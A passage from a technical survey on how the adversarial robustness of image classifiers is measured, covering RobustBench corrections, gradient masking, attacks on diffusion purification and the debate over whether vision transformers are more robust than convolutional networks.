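The same thing happened to the other MeanSparse models and to the network with a neural-ODE block. This table combines figures from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards and the package page of Croce and colleagues.

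| Dataset and addition | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, neural-ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, MeanSparse on Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

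In every row, the addition seems to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears in the last column. MeanSparse on ConvNeXt-L, the other ImageNet version, also ranks below its unmodified network, at 58.22% against 58.48%.

For the three CIFAR versions of MeanSparse, RobustBench attributes the lower figures to both versions of APGD combined with BPDA. This attack is a natural one to try given the formula. It keeps the thresholding on the forward pass and gives it a slope of 1 on the backward pass. The package page does not explain the ImageNet figures. The operator is the same, but that alone does not establish that the same attack produced the 58.92%.

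The testers used a different attack on the neural-ODE model. They ran APGD on the network it was built from, which has a usable gradient, and tried the resulting images on the modified model. Counting the images that worked along with AutoAttack's own successes lowered the model's accuracy by seven points and moved it from fifth place to sixteenth.

There is no longer evidence that MeanSparse makes networks more robust, but these results don't show that it makes them less robust. The modified models were tested with an attack written for them as well as AutoAttack, and adding attacks can only lower a score. Extra attacks might also slightly lower the scores of the unmodified networks. On ImageNet, the modified models trail the unmodified ones by only 32 and 13 images.

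Some recent work still uses the old figures. In July 2026, Bunzel called a MeanSparse network the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28% robust accuracy, although its best known robust accuracy of 73.10% puts it second. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (November 2026) instead uses the lower figure, 58.92%, for MeanSparse Swin-L on ImageNet.

### MixedNUTS

MixedNUTS also builds on finished networks, but its designers wrote their own adaptive attack. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one that has higher clean accuracy, and it needs no further training. Leaving out some details, the probability it gives to each class is

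p(x) = (1 − α) · p_accurate(x) + α · p_robust(x)

where α is the weight of the robust network. An attacker can usually make the accurate network as wrong as they like, so the design relies on the robust network winning the argument. Let m be the robust network's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. The accurate network can favour a wrong class by at most 1, so the combined model is certain to keep the correct label if

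α · m > 1 − α

With α = 0.6, m must exceed two thirds. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS increases this difference by applying a nonlinear function to the robust network's scores. When the robust network's confidence is low, the accurate network can determine the prediction, and on unaltered photographs it is usually right.

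On ImageNet, MixedNUTS has 81.48% clean accuracy, the highest among the robust models on the leaderboard, and 58.50% robust accuracy. ARES Swin-L has 78.92% clean accuracy and 59.56% robust accuracy, so MixedNUTS is 2.6 points better on clean images and 1.1 points worse under attack. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS raises clean accuracy from 75.22% for the robust network alone to 83.08%, and lowers robust accuracy only from 42.66% to 41.80%.

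A mixed model is hard to attack because the accurate network's probabilities barely respond to small changes when it is very confident, and because the attack has to overcome two networks that may require different changes. According to RobustBench, the designers' adapted version of AutoAttack lowered measured robust accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.91% to 41.80% on CIFAR-100. These drops are much smaller than those for MeanSparse, and the designers reported the lower figures themselves.

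That is better than no adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which their designers had also tested with adaptive attacks. An attack by someone with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence.

### Warning flags

AutoAttack checks for signs that its result may be wrong. It warns the user if a model's output changes between runs, if gradients are zero, or if the model runs an optimisation when it classifies an image, all of which the entry rules exclude. It also warns if a model outputs probabilities instead of raw scores, because rounding can then make the gradient inaccurate.

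For models already on the leaderboard, the most important warning is the one described earlier for a further drop in accuracy under Square Attack. RobustBench marks models that trigger this warning as potentially unreliable.

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, RobustBench flags k-winners-take-all and the neural-ODE model, which had the two largest corrections, at 11.1 and 7.1 points. It does not flag either version of MeanSparse, although their figures fell by 2.2 and 3.1 points. The test behind the flag can only detect a problem if Square Attack succeeds where the other attacks fail. Square Attack is much weaker than gradient-based attacks when gradients are informative, and MeanSparse blocks only part of the gradient. Square Attack can therefore do worse than APGD even though the blocking weakens APGD. An unflagged model may still have an inflated score, and about thirty older entries have no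 result for this test.

Some errors are visible in the reported results, without running any code. The designers of the error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where no ten-class classifier can beat guessing (about 10%). In another of the thirteen papers, an attack with no limit on perturbation size still failed on some inputs, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that the test contained a mistake.

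Reviewers can overlook signs that a robustness evaluation is flawed. Sabre, a CIFAR-10 defence, appeared at a leading computer security conference in 2024. Its designers, who included no adaptive attack in their evaluation, claimed that the best attacks succeeded only 11% of the time at 8/255, compared with 29% against the strongest earlier defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that the designers also reported higher accuracy under attack than without one, which the definition of robust accuracy rules out.

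### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" dispute

Attacks can have bugs as well. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". They reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and feeds them to one network together. It then makes a separate prediction from each of several layers inside the network and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax:

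1. For each layer, subtract the highest score from all the scores, so that the layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the layers' scores.

The aim is to stop one fooled layer from deciding the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had a reason for confidence besides the AutoAttack results. When they started from a blank image and let an attack change it without limit towards a class such as "cat", features of that class appeared. Robust networks often behave this way, and it suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

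Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. They first checked the original attack with a unit test, which involves retraining the last layer of the defended network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the attack on the modified network. An adequate attack should succeed every time, but the original one succeeded only 60% of the time.

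They then trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked it at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … run on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
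| Best result per image, including a version of APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence with existing techniques. Their biggest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, finding adversarial examples for that simpler model, and trying them on the real defence. This helped because an average responds smoothly to every layer, while CrossMax passes on only a few of the layers' scores at a time, and a small change to the image can alter which ones.

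The figures come from only 100 images per dataset, so the 10.9% has a standard error of about three points, which is far too small to explain the 50-point gap from AutoAttack. The released code omits the larger, adversarially trained versions for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed the best results, so nobody else could test them.

AutoAttack was never meant to be a sufficient test of a random defence like this one, and RobustBench would have excluded the defence for its randomness. But its designers had cited the AutoAttack result of 62% as evidence of robustness, and the figure was plausible enough that a reader who saw nothing else would have had little reason to doubt it.

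The first version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues had a bug. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its 8/255 budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. A pixel value could therefore move by 16/255 after two stages and by 80/255 after ten, nearly a third of the range from black to white. This made the defence look weaker than it was. Fort found the bug and described it in a 2025 note, arguing that the defence kept some real robustness when the attack stayed within its budget. The corrected report thanks him and adds results from a second team that had tested the defence independently.

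The corrected accuracy of 11% to 14% is above zero but far below the 62% and 48% that AutoAttack had measured on the same models.

To prevent similar mistakes, Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial images to disk, and a separate program loads them and runs the unmodified defence. Such a program can also compare each image with the original to check that the change is within the allowed budget. Neither step depends on how the attack worked.

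### Can AI agents write adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could replace hand-designed attacks, but they were thinking of fixed programs such as AutoAttack. An AI agent based on a language model can do much of what they did by hand, including reading a defense's paper, inspecting its code, guessing what blocks the gradient, and writing and testing an attack.

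AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark built by Carlini, Rando and colleagues in 2025, tests whether an agent can produce adversarial images that defeat a given defence. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as clean exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. An agent using a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Much of the difficulty evidently came from working with untidy research code, more than from the ideas behind the attacks.

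Those results are from early 2025, and language models have become far better at programming since then, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The task also suits automation unusually well, because an agent can try hundreds of variations on an attack and a short program can check each result against the original images and the unmodified defence. If agents become reliable at it, a leaderboard could test every new model with its own adaptive attack, not just the models that a sceptical expert chooses to examine.

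## How are defences that randomise or clean the image evaluated?

RobustBench excludes models whose output varies between runs, but papers on such defences still report AutoAttack scores on ImageNet. They need these scores for comparison with adversarially trained models, nearly all of which have one. AutoAttack also has a "rand" version for random defences. However, its strongest attacks need accurate gradients through the whole defence, which testers often lacked for several years.

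The main example is diffusion purification, which adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) to remove it. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Removing the noise is meant to remove the adversarial change too.

### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It processes an image x′ in three steps:

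1. It shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise: √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, each with a little fresh randomness.
3. The classifier labels the cleaned image.

On ImageNet, DiffPure runs the first 15% of the diffusion process that turns an image into pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.79 at that point, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 59 brightness levels, while an adversarial change of four levels shrinks to about 3.5. More noise would hide the adversarial change better, but it would also destroy the object in the photograph.

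DiffPure works with existing classifiers and needs no adversarial training. Nie and colleagues tested it at 4/255 on 512 ImageNet photographs. They ran both the standard and "rand" versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower result.

| Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Best adversarially trained rival, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
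| DeiT-S (a small transformer) | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% (from another paper) |

DiffPure's 40.93% was measured on 512 images, so it is not directly comparable with RobustBench scores, which use 5,000. The rival ResNet-50 scores 34.96% on RobustBench's images, three points less than on the 512. Putting DiffPure's score into the RobustBench table would therefore double its lead over that model, from three points to six. Even the three-point lead was weak evidence, because the standard error on 512 images is about 2.2 points.

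### A gradient through 150 steps

With DiffPure's ImageNet settings, an attacker's gradient has to pass through 150 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values for every step, which takes far too much memory. Testers have used four ways around this:

- **Identity approximation.** The attacker uses BPDA as Athalye and colleagues did against image cleaning, computing the gradient as if the purifier did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works for JPEG compression and smoothing filters but poorly for diffusion models, which make large structured changes even to clean images.
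- **Adjoint method.** The attacker solves a second equation backwards from the purified image, reconstructing the intermediate images instead of storing them. Memory use stays constant, but numerical errors can spoil the gradient. Nie and colleagues used this method.
- **Surrogate process.** The attacker computes the gradient of a shorter process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps.
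- **Checkpointing.** The attacker stores only the image after each step and recomputes the network's internal values when the gradient calculation needs them. This gives the exact gradient if the code is correct.

Nie and colleagues checked the adjoint method on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer, where the error shrank as the steps got smaller. This was a reasonable way to check the equations, but a poor way to estimate the errors in a large network.

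### The 2023 revisions

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared these gradients on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy against PGD with the adjoint method, but only 46.84% against PGD with the surrogate process. *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack tailored to purification, reduced accuracy to 46.88%, where Nie and colleagues had reported 70.64%.

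A weak attack can also hide differences between defences. GDMP, another purifier, compares the image with the original input during denoising to help preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it with two kinds of guidance and with none:

| GDMP on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Identity approximation | Surrogate process |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Guidance by squared pixel difference | 75.59% | 24.06% |
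| Guidance by structural similarity | 74.02% | 6.88% |

All three versions look about equally robust in the first column. The second column shows that guidance made the defence much weaker, probably because guidance carries some of the adversarial change back into the cleaned image.

Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was weaker than PGD against DiffPure, which kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. One likely reason is that APGD shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, and random noise can make the loss seem to fall even when the attack is making progress. Lee and Kim recommended PGD with gradients averaged over random draws.

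Their ImageNet revision was much smaller. At 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 38.71% robust accuracy, 2.2 points below the original figure. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 39.11% under PGD, so DiffPure no longer led. The ImageNet test was lighter, with 20 PGD steps instead of the 200 used on CIFAR-10.

Purification did not help adversarially trained classifiers either, although Nie and colleagues had reported that it did. Without a purifier, one CIFAR-10 classifier had 69.03% accuracy under PGD. Adding a purifier lowered this to 58.24% or 52.97%, depending on the amount of noise.

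### Averaging gradients over random draws

Each run of a purifier uses new noise and gives a different gradient, so attackers use expectation over transformation, as they did against mixup inference. Over N runs, the averaged gradient is

g = (1/N) Σ_i ∇_x L( f(φ_i(x′)), y )

where φ_i is the purifier with its i-th draw of noise and f is the classifier. The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many draws halve it.

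Averaging works best if one change to the image can fool the classifier on most draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that purifiers often don't meet this condition. Suppose that raising a pixel value helps the attack on six of ten draws, with a slope of +2, but hurts it on the other four, with a slope of −4. The average slope is −0.4, so PGD lowers the value, which helps the attack on only four draws.

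DiffHammer estimates which random purifications could be defeated by the same change to the image and gives them more weight. It also combines the gradients at the purifier's output and backpropagates the result through one representative purification instead of all ten. This shortcut makes the attack about ten times faster and only slightly weaker.

On 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's average accuracy over random draws to 42.54%, while PGD lowered it to 52.73%. On 256 images from ten easy ImageNet classes at 4/255, DiffHammer lowered it to 38.36% and PGD to 54.30%. The ten-class results aren't comparable with full ImageNet results, because the attacker has only nine wrong labels to aim for.

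### One try, ten tries or a majority vote

If an attack succeeds on a share p of the draws for an image, and the draws are independent, the chance that the defence holds is

one try: 1 − p

m tries, where one success is enough: (1 − p)^m

majority vote over K purified copies, K odd: Σ_(k<K/2) C(K, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(K−k)

The last formula assumes that all the wrong votes agree on a label. If they don't, the vote is harder to defeat. Suppose the classifier gets every unaltered image right and the attack succeeds on 20% of draws. Robust accuracy is 80% for one try, 0.8^10 ≈ 10.7% for ten tries, and 98.8% for a vote over eleven copies.

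| Where the attack succeeds | One try | Ten tries | Vote over eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of draws for every image | 80% | 10.7% | 98.8% |
| 60% of draws for every image | 40% | 0.01% | 24.7% |
| Every draw for 20% of images, none for the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A vote helps the defender when the attack fails on most draws and hurts the defender when the attack succeeds on most. The first and last rows have the same one-try score, so a reader cannot work out from that score alone how the defence would do under the other two rules.

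Real purifiers fall between these patterns. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, Wang, Fu and colleagues found that 46.3% of images failed on some random draws but not others. Robust accuracy averaged 42.54% across draws, but fell to 22.66% when an image had to be classified correctly on all ten. Even without an attack, this stricter rule lowered accuracy from 90.98% to 76.56%.

The right rule depends on the threat model. Wang, Fu and colleagues had in mind an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, for example to a login system. For an attacker with only one chance, the one-try score is more relevant. The models on RobustBench always give the same label to the same image, so each model gets the same score under all three rules.

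The published "ten tries" scores come from a harsher test than submitting one finished image ten times. The testers check ten fresh random draws after each step of the attack and count the image as a failure as soon as one draw fails, so over 100 steps an image may be tested on 1,000 draws. Some of those failures may be flukes that an attacker could not easily repeat.

### Corrected gradients

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) found errors in earlier gradient code, including DiffHammer's. That code ran the purifier with small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger. Some checkpointing code could also recompute the steps at slightly different times because of rounding. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, this timing mismatch made the gradient error about as large as the gradient itself. For guided purifiers, earlier code ignored how the image affects the output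 through the guidance.

The next table lists successive results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers and scoring rules differ, so the drops are not all due to better attacks.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Test images | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | one try | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | one try | 51.13% |
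| Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-70-16 | 512 | any failure in ten | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | any failure in ten | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | vote over ten | 39.45% |

Scoring explains much of the difference between the last two rows, which come from the same type of attack. Better gradients also matter. Under the vote, accuracy was 43.75% with the surrogate process and 4.3 points (11 images) lower with exact gradients. Correcting the gradients in DiffHammer lowered its result from 22.66% to 10.16%, though on a different sample.

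Kassis and colleagues argue that accurate gradients make special attacks such as DiffHammer unnecessary. The diffusion model is a neural network, so an attacker can steer it into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. Their evidence is mixed. On DiffPure, the corrected DiffHammer left 10.16% accuracy and the standard attack left 17.19%, a difference of 18 images. They attribute this difference to chance, but it is more than twice its standard error. On GDMP, when a vote decided the predictions, the standard attack did better, leaving 16.8% accuracy compared with 25.39% for DiffHammer.

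On ImageNet at 4/255, Kassis and colleagues used 256 photographs, averaged each gradient over 16 draws and scored eight purified copies.

| Classifier behind DiffPure | Nie and colleagues, one try | Lee and Kim, one try | Kassis and colleagues, vote over eight | Kassis and colleagues, any failure in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 38.71% | – | – |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | – | 29.69% | 12.11% |
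| DeiT-S | 43.18% | – | 32.81% | 21.09% |

DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 does worse than adversarial training, even under the vote that Kassis and colleagues propose as the better way to deploy a purifier. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 at 38.14%, more than eight points higher. The standard error on 256 images is about 2.9 points, so the choice of images probably doesn't explain the gap.

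These tests take so much computation that small samples are hard to avoid. One attack step with eight draws takes about 75 seconds per ImageNet photograph on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, 100 steps with 16 draws would take about four hours for each photograph on which the attack never succeeds.

### Defenders' replies

Designers of newer purifiers have largely accepted the criticism of the early tests. *ADBM* (2024) calls the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and develops a stronger one. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adopts Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients. *NADD* (January 2026) acknowledges that the adjoint method can overstate robustness, and averages over 20 draws on 512 images. *AMRM-Pure* (July 2026), whose tests include ImageNet, uses 200 PGD steps with exact gradients and 20 draws. It also runs AutoAttack for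 comparison with adversarial training.

The dispute continues over an attack that Kassis and colleagues designed to defeat the majority vote. The attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of an l-infinity budget, so its results don't belong in an l-infinity ranking. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.00% with all three classifiers. *TARO* (May 2026) reports that its purifier kept 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, while a version of DiffPure fell to 0.0%.

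That figure needs an independent test, because high scores for new purifiers have fallen sharply before. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had missed the gradient through the guidance. They lowered the figure to 25.78% under a majority vote, and to 2.73% when a single failure in 128 draws counted as a successful attack.

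Some 2026 figures still come from attacks that ignore the purifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), which is mainly about a different use of purification, reports 65.6% accuracy on a sample of ImageNet photographs. The adversarial examples were made by running AutoAttack against the classifier alone, and were then purified. DiffPure scored 67.01% in a similar test by Nie and colleagues, but their adaptive attack, though flawed, still reduced this to 40.93%.

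## Were early reports that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks correct?

In 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers were harder to attack than convolutional networks. They were right about some of the networks they tested, but only for changes much smaller than the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Later that year, *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared an adversarially trained transformer with an adversarially trained convolutional network of similar size at 4/255 and found almost no difference in robustness.

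### How the two families process an image

In a convolutional network such as a ResNet, a typical 3 × 3 filter combines each position with its eight neighbours, so information from distant parts of a photograph comes together only after many layers.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the photograph into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels each, which makes 196 patches for a 224 × 224 image. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and relates the patches to one another by self-attention. For each patch i, an attention layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, and then takes a weighted average of all the patches' values:

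z_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j, with w_ij = exp( q_i·k_j / √d ) / Σ_l exp( q_i·k_l / √d )

where d is the length of each query and key. If there were only three patches and their scores q_i·k_j / √d were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Any patch can draw on any other within a single layer.

Convolution builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. A ViT has to learn this from data, so developers usually pre-trained it on a larger dataset before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. Many of the convolutional networks in the early comparisons were trained only on ImageNet.

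### The 2021 comparisons

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) made the strongest case for transformers in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They downloaded normally trained ImageNet networks and attacked each on 1,000 images, using 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. The attack budgets ranged from 0.001 to 0.01, or about 0.25 to 2.5 brightness levels.

| Network | Type | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.005 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
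|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | transformer | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 24.9% | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a perturbation size of 0.001, the two ViTs have a large lead over the two ResNets, and the lead is not the result of a weak attack. ViT-S/16 is 27 points ahead of ResNet50-32x4d under PGD and 35 points ahead under AutoAttack, which is stronger. Not all transformers have this lead, however. Swin-S, which computes attention only within small windows of the image, is ahead of both ResNets under PGD but behind both under AutoAttack.

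Shao and colleagues attributed the ViTs' greater robustness to less reliance on fine patterns such as edges and lines. They filtered the changes that PGD had made to the images at 0.01. When they added back only the fine-grained part, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d kept 3.3%. With only the coarse part, ViT-B/16 kept 55.8% and ResNet50-32x4d kept 59.0%.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared ViTs with ResNets while varying the amount of training data. Some networks of each type were trained on ImageNet alone, and others were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k (about 13 million images) or JFT-300M (300 million). The attacks were the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD, both with a budget of one brightness level. Each figure below is an average over four networks.

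| Training data | ViT, FGSM | ResNet, FGSM | ViT, PGD | ResNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 29.1% | 23.4% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 37.5% | 41.8% | 16.8% | 13.0% |
| JFT-300M, then ImageNet | 33.2% | 43.0% | 13.1% | 14.7% |

Under PGD, the ViTs' nine-point lead shrinks to about four points with pretraining on ImageNet-21k and disappears with JFT-300M. The ImageNet-21k ResNets are more robust than the ViTs under FGSM, but less robust under PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's single gradient step is unusually effective against ViTs because their first layer processes a whole patch in one linear step. They concluded that the two families were equally vulnerable to PGD.

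Their version of PGD was not a strong one, with only eight steps of an eighth of the budget each.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, used a much larger perturbation budget of 0.062, or about 16/255. They attacked three ViTs and four convolutional networks, testing each only on images it had classified correctly. PGD, APGD and two other iterative attacks reduced the accuracy of all seven networks to 0.0%. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that ViTs offered no extra security against white-box attacks.

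Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) concluded in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but their l-infinity results were mixed. ViT-S/16 did best under PGD, but the ResNets did about as well as the larger ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16. For AutoAttack, they averaged the results at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Such an average can favour one network even if all its advantage comes from the smallest budget.

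They also explained the advantage differently from Shao and colleagues. In their examples, the changes that fooled a ResNet were mostly coarse patterns, while those that fooled a ViT were both coarse and fine. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to fine patterns, because attacks on them should then consist mainly of fine patterns.

### Why these results say little about 4/255

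All of these networks were trained in the ordinary way, and at a perturbation size of 4/255 a strong attack fools such networks on almost every image, whether they are transformers or convolutional networks. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, ViT-S/16's lead over ResNet50-32x4d under AutoAttack fell from 35 percentage points at a perturbation size of 0.001 to 6 at 0.003, half a point at 0.005 and nothing at 0.01. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is about 0.016, more than one and a half times the largest of these sizes.

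Bai and colleagues confirmed this with two networks of nearly equal size. With perturbations limited to 0.001, the small transformer DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and a ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At a limit of 4/255, both had 0.0%.

The smallest budget also matters little in practice, because saving the image in an ordinary file rounds each value to the nearest whole brightness level, which erases a change of a quarter of a level.

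A lead at 0.001 might still matter if it predicted which network would be more robust after adversarial training. There is no strong reason to expect this, because adversarial training changes all of a network's weights. Aldahdooh and colleagues quote an early finding by Shao and colleagues that, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a ViT was no more robust than a large convolutional network. Aldahdooh and colleagues left their own comparison of adversarially trained networks for later because they could not make it fair.

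### The matched comparison by Bai and colleagues

Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B, which has more than three times as many parameters, and did not account for differences in training. They chose DeiT-S as the transformer because it is close to ResNet-50 in size and can be trained on ImageNet alone.

| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 25 million | about 22 million |
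| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 100 | 100 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Strong augmentation | none | RandAug, MixUp, CutMix |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU |

The first four rows match closely, but the last three do not. Augmentation alters the training images at random. RandAug distorts them, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The optimiser is the rule that updates the weights. An activation function is the simple nonlinear step the network applies to each signal inside it.

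Bai and colleagues then adversarially trained both networks at 4/255, using a single-step attack to save computation. With its usual augmentation, DeiT-S failed to learn and reached only about 4% accuracy against five-step PGD, because strong augmentation and adversarial changes together made the training images too hard. Increasing the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this accuracy to about 44%.

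They also tried to swap the two training recipes. DeiT-S trained stably with the ResNet's optimiser and no strong augmentation, but its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 8.4 points lower. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. The activation function was the only part of the transformer recipe that helped ResNet-50.

ReLU sets negative signals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged:

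ReLU(v) = max(0, v)

GELU(v) = v · Φ(v)

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than v. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as a signal passes zero, while the slope of GELU changes smoothly. Earlier work had found that the abrupt jump in ReLU weakens adversarial training.

| Network after adversarial training | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
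| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

With ReLU, the ResNet was 9.1 points behind DeiT-S under AutoAttack. Changing the ResNet's activation function, without adding any attention layers, closed the whole gap and slightly raised its clean accuracy. Retraining either network would probably move its score by more than 0.01 points, so a tie this close should not be expected to reproduce. Bai and colleagues concluded that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks against l-infinity attacks.

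This is good evidence against the claim that attention by itself makes a network robust at 4/255. It is weaker evidence that transformers and convolutional networks are equally robust in general, because it comes from one pair of small networks trained for 100 epochs against a single-step attack. The two networks also used different optimisers and augmentation, so the experiment did not completely isolate the effect of architecture.

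### What produced the first conclusion

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, and this difference in training data can affect robustness substantially. In averages from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had 16.8% accuracy under PGD, while ResNets trained only on ImageNet had 6.2%. Giving the ResNets the same pre-training reduced the gap from 10.6 points to less than four.

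More data does not always help, however. Shao and colleagues tested two convolutional networks pre-trained on about 100 million and 940 million images. At a perturbation size of 0.001, their accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.5% and 8.1%, while ResNet50-32x4d, which was not pre-trained, reached 13.2%. These networks also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

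**The training method.** Shao and colleagues tested four transformers of almost the same design, each with 12 layers and about 87 million parameters. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, their accuracy ranged from 20.4% to 59.8%:

- DeiT-B, trained on ImageNet with strong augmentation, had 20.4%.
- ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, had 39.8%.
- A version of DeiT-B that also learned from a convolutional network's predictions had 42.7%.
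- A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work after small changes to them, had 59.8%.

This 39-point range is larger than the 27-point gap between the pre-trained ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d. The result of comparing one transformer with one convolutional network could therefore depend mostly on how their developers trained them.

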